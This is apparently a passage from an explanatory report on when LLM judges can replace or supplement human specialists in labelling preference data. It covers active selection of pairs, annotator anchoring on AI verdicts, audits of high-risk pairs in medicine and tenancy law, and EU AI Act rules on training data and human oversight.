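Passing pairs to people helps only if people label those pairs more accurately than the judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), an AI fact-checker and paid raters each judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the raters' majority verdict was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

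Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that sending a model's uncertain answers to people barely helped on a harder mix of questions, covering expert knowledge, long documents and deception. It raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence didn't help to find these because it was about as high on wrong answers as on right ones.

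Both experiments used crowdworkers. Lawyers should do much better on tenancy law, and the team can check this by running the Alternative Annotator Test on the pairs where the judge has low confidence.

Even lawyers sometimes disagree about these pairs. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, an average of 90.2% of annotators chose the majority answer on pairs that the judges labeled, but only 81.5% did on pairs that the judges declined to label. Suppose that in the earlier example, one lawyer agrees with the majority of lawyers on 82% of unsure pairs and 90% of confident ones, and that the judge's 62% and 92% also measure agreement with that majority. Spending 1,500 labels on unsure pairs would then add 1,500 × (0.82 − 0.62) = 300 correct labels, not 570. On confident pairs, replacing the judge's label with one lawyer's would make the data slightly worse. If a lawyer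 disagrees with a confident judge, it is worth asking a second lawyer before changing the label.

Confident errors may also become more common in models trained on AI labels. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence. The range was 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5. If a reward model trained on a judge's labels behaves the same way, its confidence will be a poor guide to which pairs people should check.

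### Whether choosing pairs trains a better model

The priority rule is a good way to clean a dataset, but correcting more labels doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Pairs that confuse the judge often contain two answers of similar quality, and Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs with a large quality gap were more useful for training.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, work out which labels teach a reward model most about which answer in each pair is better. The model estimates the gap between the two answers' scores, with a margin of error that shrinks as labels come in. If the whole range lies above or below zero, the winner is already clear. They therefore choose the pair with the largest value of

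margin of error − size of the estimated gap

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Zhao and Jun's rule picks pair B. Choosing the pair with the widest margin would select A, whose winner is already clear, and choosing the one with the smallest gap would select C, where a label can't change much.

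The new rule can require far fewer labels. Suppose there are d unrelated kinds of pair, one with a small true gap of ε and the rest with a true gap of 1. Choosing the widest margin takes on the order of d/ε² labels, because people keep labelling every kind until the hardest is settled. The new rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 kinds and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is roughly 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

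This analysis assumes that scores are a linear function of fixed features, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that there are no exact ties. Its goal is to find the better answer in every pair, however close the scores. When the scores differ by 0.1, people choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time, yet about half of the 200 labels would go to that kind of pair. The tenancy-law team would do better to record a tie once it knows the gap is small.

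Zhao and Jun also tested the rule on Anthropic's human preference data, training a simple reward model on features from a small Gemma model. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model predicted people's choices more accurately when the rule selected its training pairs than when any of five other methods did, including random selection. Zhao and Jun didn't train a policy on the results.

Hakimi and colleagues found much less benefit. They started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 at a time until they had 530, choosing each batch either at random or by one of four selection methods. No method reliably beat random choice. The best one picked the comments the classifier was least certain about. With human labels, its score averaged 0.658 over the whole process, compared with 0.647 for random choice. A language model had already removed comments unrelated to immigration, which probably left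 less room for the selection methods to improve on random choice.

Labelling more comments helped more than choosing them carefully. The 530 human labels cost $44, while GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28. On three of the four base models, training on the GPT-5.2 labels gave scores about 5 to 7 points higher on a 100-point scale than training on the human labels. However, the task was to answer yes-or-no questions about single comments, and the crowdworkers cost only 8 cents per label.

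### Combining chosen labels with AI labels

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on mathematics and physics problems, using labels from the policy's own answers and from a more reliable labeller, called the oracle. In each round, the policy answers every problem eight times. The most common final answer becomes the preferred one and the least common becomes the rejected one. The oracle then checks 300 pairs. Some are the pairs whose most common answer had the fewest votes. Others had many votes but come from problems unlike those the policy is known to have solved, where confident errors are most likely. CoAct trains the policy on the checked pairs and on the remaining pairs with many votes. It also has the policy write new problems similar to those it has solved.

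The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy after four rounds. The methods in the second and third rows train only on pairs that the oracle has checked.

| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | WebInstruct (physics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| Random pairs | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Best other selection method | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| CoAct, checked pairs only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
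| CoAct, complete | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

The complete method did best on all three sets of problems. But when it used only the checked pairs, it did worse than the best competing selection method on each set, and no better than random choice on MATH. Its advantage came from the additional AI labels and new problems, not from a better choice of pairs to check.

Its search for confident errors worked well. Among pairs with many votes, 83% to 87% of those it picked as unfamiliar had the wrong label, compared with 70% to 74% of those it picked for having the fewest votes.

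The paper also gives a formula for the value of adding AI labels to human ones. If all the human labels are correct and AI labels are wrong at random with probability e, then

shortfall with human labels alone / shortfall with both ≥ √(1 + N_AI(1 − 2e)² / N_human)

where the shortfall is how far the policy is from the best possible one. In the first example, the team has 1,500 lawyers' labels and 8,500 judge's labels, of which 1,130 are wrong. The ratio is about 2, so a policy trained on the lawyers' labels alone would fall at least twice as far short. This doesn't hold if the judge's errors are consistent, such as always favouring longer answers.

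The main experiments used GPT-5, given the correct answers, as the oracle instead of people. The method also needs problems with one right answer. If a policy writes eight different letters about a broken boiler, all eight may be good, and rewarding the most common kind would only make its letters more alike.

### Showing annotators the judge's verdict

A lawyer who sees the judge's verdict and explanation first might work faster or notice something they would have missed, but they might also just agree with it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled the themes in quotes from community discussions. On the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident with help but did no better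 on questions that tested whether they had understood the task.

Their labels moved much closer to GPT-4's. The majority of annotators gave 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested when they worked without help, and 81% to 87% when they could see the suggestions. The number of quotes labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the assisted labels, its measured accuracy also rose from 0.47 to 0.79 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), although its own labels hadn't changed.

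Showing lawyers the judge's verdicts before they label would make an audit unreliable. If the judge agrees with the lawyers' own judgment on 75% of pairs, but they copy its verdict on 40% of pairs, the audit will report 85% agreement (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75).

Assistance can still improve accuracy, depending on what people see. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of it on the sentences where their AI fact-checker was least confident. Only one form significantly improved the raters' overall accuracy. It showed them the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

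Also showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. In the study of harder questions, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy on low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted the model's correct answers. This was barely above the model's own 37.7%, and they didn't become significantly better at catching its mistakes.

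Evidence can also stop helping as raters gain practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Lawyers who know tenancy law well may also gain little from assistance.

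The tenancy-law team should therefore hide the judge's verdict and explanation from labelers whenever it needs an independent opinion. This includes all pairs in the audit sample or calibration set, and all pairs that are a matter of taste. For pairs that depend on a fact, the team can show labelers the relevant law and highlight the deadline in each answer, without revealing the judge's verdict.

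If the team wants lawyers to benefit from the judge's explanation too, it can show them the explanation after they record their own choice, then let them revise it. Research cited by Jain and colleagues found that deciding first can reduce people's over-reliance on AI advice. The team should keep both choices, using the first to measure the judge and the second for training. If lawyers often switch to the judge's side, a second lawyer can label some of those pairs without seeing the verdict, to check whether the first lawyer was right to switch.

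## Whether a judge may have the last word in high-risk settings

A setting is high-risk here if a rare wrong label can teach the policy to do serious harm. Medicine, self-harm, law and dangerous capabilities, such as making a weapon, can all be high-risk. Even the tenancy-law team will meet such cases. Suppose a tenant facing eviction asks about the appeal deadline and adds that they can't see a way to go on. One answer explains the deadline in detail and ignores the last remark. The other asks whether the tenant is safe, gives a crisis line and explains the deadline briefly. A judge instructed to reward legal accuracy and detail may well choose the first answer.

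A judge has the last word if no person checks its labels or the rules behind them. By this definition, the judge in Constitutional AI didn't have the last word on harmlessness, because people wrote its principles and compared the finished assistants.

The argument against letting the judge make the final decision rests on four claims. The judge may miss the same dangers that the policy misses. Training then moves the policy towards whatever the judge overrates. Average accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because dangerous pairs are rare. Finally, someone has to be accountable for the standard used to label the data, and a model can't be. The claim about training holds for any method that rewards the answers a judge prefers, but the other three need testing.

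### Shared blind spots

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested whether models detect that a question is incomplete. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 health conversations. A safe answer would point out the gap, express suitable doubt or ask a question. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all 50, and the same four models then judged every answer. Two independent clinicians rated a sample of 50 answers without seeing the models' verdicts.

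The four judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the sample, while one clinician accepted 52% and the other 70%. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The judges unanimously accepted 31 answers. The stricter clinician rejected 8 of these and the more lenient one rejected 5, so agreement among judges from four companies did not guarantee safety.

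The study is small, and by Afrasyab's own count, 14 of the 33 different prompts in the sample still contained enough information to answer after the deletion. But leaving out the unsuitable cases widened the gap between the judges and the human ratings. The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 74% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.47, so the size of the blind spot depends on which clinician's ratings are used as the standard.

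A judge's bias towards its own answers can affect safety. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed scoring criteria, Pombal and colleagues found that this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about emergency referrals were more vulnerable than those about accuracy. However, their reference was a majority vote of other models, not physicians' ratings. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' scores instead and found no systematic self-preference in Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5 on four clinical tasks.

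Shared blind spots are therefore a risk, but their size varies between tasks. To measure them, the team needs specialists, rather than more models, to label some of the pairs on which all its judges agree.

### A hundred wrong labels among 100,000

Suppose the team's dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and the judge mislabels 100 of the dangerous ones. These errors lower its overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A random audit of 1,000 pairs would contain one of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is

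(1 − 100/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

Even if the audit includes a dangerous error, the team could easily overlook its importance. If lawyers disagree with the judge on 20% of ordinary pairs, that error will be one disagreement among about 200.

The table compares this audit with audits aimed at the dangerous pairs, assuming that one lawyer labels each pair at the $17 price used earlier and recognises every error.

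| Pairs the lawyer reads | Cost | Dangerous errors found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random pairs | $17,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30 dangerous pairs | $510 | 3 | 4% |
| 100 dangerous pairs | $1,700 | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| All 1,000 dangerous pairs | $17,000 | 100 | 0% |

A lawyer could read every high-risk pair for the price of the random audit. The judge saves a great deal of money on the other 99,000 pairs, but very little on the high-risk ones, where its errors matter most.

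The dangerous pairs are hard to find. If the team uses the same judge to find them, it may miss the ones it also mislabels. Suppose it flags 800 of the 1,000 dangerous pairs, and these include only 40 of the 100 errors. An audit of the flagged pairs would find an error rate of 5% instead of 10%, and the other 60 errors would stay in pairs that nobody plans to read. The team should therefore also select pairs by topic and keyword, and have specialists write some dangerous questions. It should flag too many pairs rather than too few, because reading 3,000 to catch nearly all of the 1,000 would cost $51,000, which is 3% of the $1.7 million that lawyers would charge to label the whole dataset.

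The harm from 100 wrong labels depends on where they fall. If they are scattered at random among the dangerous pairs, the 900 correct labels will mostly outweigh them. But if the dataset has 120 pairs in which a tenant hints at suicide, and all 100 errors fall there, five-sixths of the labels on that kind of question will train the policy to give the wrong response.

A study of suicide risk shows that overall agreement can reveal little about the worst cases. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, generated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users with different levels of risk. Six clinicians, three per conversation, rated five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Four judges then completed the same rating form. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where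 1 means full agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with clinicians' consensus | Share of "High Potential for Harm" ratings caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 84.9% |

Of the four judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement but missed the largest share of the ratings that clinicians considered most harmful. GPT-5.2 missed the smallest share, although its overall agreement was lower. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a team that chose its judge by overall agreement would have picked the one that missed the largest share. The researchers, who work for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, also conclude that the judges miss too much.

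### Answering for the standard

An audit can show that a judge gave the wrong deadline, but some legal questions have no single correct answer. For *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about legal standards. One question was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. About half the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. Each model estimated the reasonable amount 20 times per question.

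The models' answers broadly followed people's but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers also tended to be more favourable to governments and corporations, and closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. The participants were laypeople, and the questions didn't include the facts of a real case, so the study can't show how a judge would compare two full answers. But if the same leaning affects a judge's labels, a policy trained on those labels could learn to advise tenants to accept terms many of them would consider unreasonable.

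More accurate labels can't settle how much notice is reasonable, because accuracy has to be measured against a standard. Somebody at the company has to choose that standard instead of letting the judge's habits set it by default. They also have to explain it to a tenant who complains and change it if it turns out to be unfair.

An advantage of AI labels is that written principles are easier to inspect than the private opinions of hundreds of annotators, and a lawyer can correct one sentence and have the judge relabel every pair. But reading a rule doesn't show how a judge will apply it. On one task in the study by Buckley and colleagues, three judges used the same rubric to score the same answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average of 74% of the available points, as physicians did, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%.

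*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of a Polish legal exam, found a similar problem with an older judge, GPT-4o. The model received the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, then marked answers that other models had written. It gave higher marks than the examining committee every time and overlooked many of the weaknesses that the committee had pointed out. A person checking a rule therefore has to see how the judge applies it to real cases.

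### When a judge matches the specialists

One argument for giving judges more authority is that people also make mistakes, get tired and sometimes cheat. In the early comparison by Lee and colleagues, the policy trained on AI labels gave harmless answers more often than the one trained on human labels. Specialists can also disagree badly. In the suicide study, the most common disagreement between clinicians was between the best rating and the most harmful one, accounting for 27.5% of 229 disagreements. A fair test therefore compares the judge with real specialists, including their errors and disagreements.

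On some tasks, judges pass that test. Buckley and colleagues collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from clinicians and AI models. They gave several judges the published rubrics and measured how often each judge's score matched a physician's. The table shows the best judge on each task.

| Task | Best judge | Agreement with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
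| Teaching cases with virtual patients | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Real emergency-department cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| Published diagnostic puzzles | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Decisions about treatment | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

The best judge matched the physicians on three of the five tasks but fell short on the other two, including treatment decisions, where a wrong label could do the most direct harm. On the landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. A hospital that chose its judge by reputation could therefore have made a serious mistake, and it would have needed physicians' scores to find out that Gemini was the one to use.

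Specialists can also train a judge. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a small open model, on physicians' scores from between 2 and 46 cases per task. On three tasks, the fine-tuned model agreed with physicians at least as closely as they agreed with each other, and it can run inside a hospital without sending patient data elsewhere. Showing the same model five scored examples in its prompt was less reliable, and lowered agreement on the virtual-patient task from 76% to 67%. But a fine-tuned judge can inherit faults from the physicians who scored its training cases. This one gave full marks to a borderline diagnosis, possibly because those physicians had been lenient.

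A larger study in German found a similar level of agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark five models' answers to 3,800 medical questions. The best of nine judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, while individual physicians reached 0.709 with the consensus of their colleagues.

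The physicians could decline to mark an answer if they lacked the expertise, and did so more often on questions they found difficult. Seven of the nine judges declined at most 0.51% of the time, and two of the strongest never did. The team therefore can't rely on a judge to decline pairs that need a specialist.

A panel of language-model judges has done better than a second human panel at scoring hospital diagnoses. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared both panels' scores with those of the original expert panels. For quality of reasoning, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the experts', compared with 0.44 for the second human panel. The judges also made fewer severe errors. For safety, however, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.52 and 0.50. The second human panel also scored only 30 cases, while the judges scored 300.

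Judges in healthcare often agree with experts, but the rate depends heavily on how agreement is measured. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots that act as counsellors, a judge agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of harm verdicts. Its kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, so much of that agreement could have come from chance.

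A judge's reliability also depends on which quality it is judging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. The tenancy-law team would still need to test separately whether a judge that recognises correct deadlines also recognises signs of self-harm.

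Evidence from law is thinner. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, cites a study in which pooling the marks of three model judges raised agreement with experts by up to 0.15 over the best single judge. The study measured agreement by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model judge compared answers about statutes with official answers and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It accepted about 3% of the answers that the raters considered incorrect and rejected 15% of those they considered correct. This judge was too strict, but the one in the Polish exam was too lenient, so the team can't assume that a language model judging legal answers will err towards strictness. The human raters were two of the paper's authors, not lawyers.

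Nearly all these studies had judges score single answers, so they don't measure the error rate for preference pairs. They also don't cover dangerous capabilities, where few people are qualified to check the labels. They do support letting a judge work alone on a type of question once specialists have shown that it performs as well as they do. Because that permission depends on the specialists' check, the judge still doesn't have the last word in the sense used here.

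A developer could also leave the labels unchecked and have people test only the trained policy. This would catch many failures before release, but only on the kinds of question that the test includes. The team would also have paid for training by then, and couldn't tell from a failed test which labels were responsible. If specialists check the labels instead and find a faulty rule, they can correct it before the policy learns from it.

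### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for training data and human oversight, but they don't specify who should label preference pairs. Whether a system counts as high-risk under the Act depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and safety components for robot-assisted surgery. A chatbot that advises tenants doesn't match any of these examples, though the team should have a lawyer check the full list.

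A general chat model can give dangerous advice about self-harm even if it wasn't built for a high-risk use. The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current rules on data for high-risk systems. Developers must have suitable practices for annotation and labelling. They must look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors.

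Article 10 doesn't require a person to assign the labels, so a developer could use a judge for all of them. But without some independent check, the developer would find it hard to show that the data meets the article's conditions. *Annex IV* (2024) also requires technical documentation to describe labelling procedures where relevant. A sensible description would include the judge's version, prompt, audit results and known errors.

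The rules on human oversight apply later, once a system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system during use, which includes being able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. In most cases where a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two qualified people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it. These rules do not require a person to check training labels, and the power to stop a running system does not extend to blocking a planned release.

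These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU changed the timetable, partly because technical standards were late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). A developer that waits for those dates would still have to decide for itself how much authority to give the judge.

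### Dividing the responsibility

The tenancy-law team could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who is responsible | What the judge may do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | A named senior lawyer, with a mental-health specialist for signs of self-harm | Point out cases that the criteria don't cover |
| Labelling ordinary pairs | The team, which monitors the judge's error rate by topic | Label alone on topics where it has passed an audit |
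| Labelling dangerous pairs | Two specialists who work separately | Label the same pairs, so that the team can measure its errors |
| Auditing | Specialists who didn't write the criteria or label the data | Suggest pairs to read, alongside other ways of choosing them |
| Stopping a release | A named manager who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date | Provide evidence |

Two specialists need to review each dangerous pair because one may make a serious mistake. If they disagree, the person who set the criteria should decide, write down the reason and add it to the judge's instructions. Narrow questions make the source of a disagreement easier to find. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two groups of Korean lawyers separately checked whether a model's reasoning covered each legal issue and predicted the right conclusion, without rating its overall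 quality.

At $17 a label, two lawyers would charge $34,000 to label the 1,000 dangerous pairs. Mental-health specialists may cost more. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that six licensed clinicians earned $300 an hour comparing answers. If each pair took ten minutes, two clinicians would cost $100 per pair, so the team should send them only the pairs that involve a possible risk to someone's safety. A small team may have to give one person several of these jobs, but whoever labels the dangerous pairs shouldn't also audit them.

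The manager needs to decide what would stop the release before seeing any results, because people are tempted to excuse failures when the launch date is near. For example, specialists could read the trained policy's answers to 300 high-risk questions that the team kept out of training. The manager would stop the release if even one answer ignored a sign of suicide risk or gave a wrong deadline that could lead to a tenant losing their home.

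If all 300 answers pass, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. That could still mean up to 100 failures in every 10,000 dangerous conversations. Reading 3,000 answers without finding a failure would lower the limit to 0.1%, but few teams could do this after every round of training. The manager therefore also needs the authority to withdraw the policy after release, and the team should keep the previous version ready to replace it.
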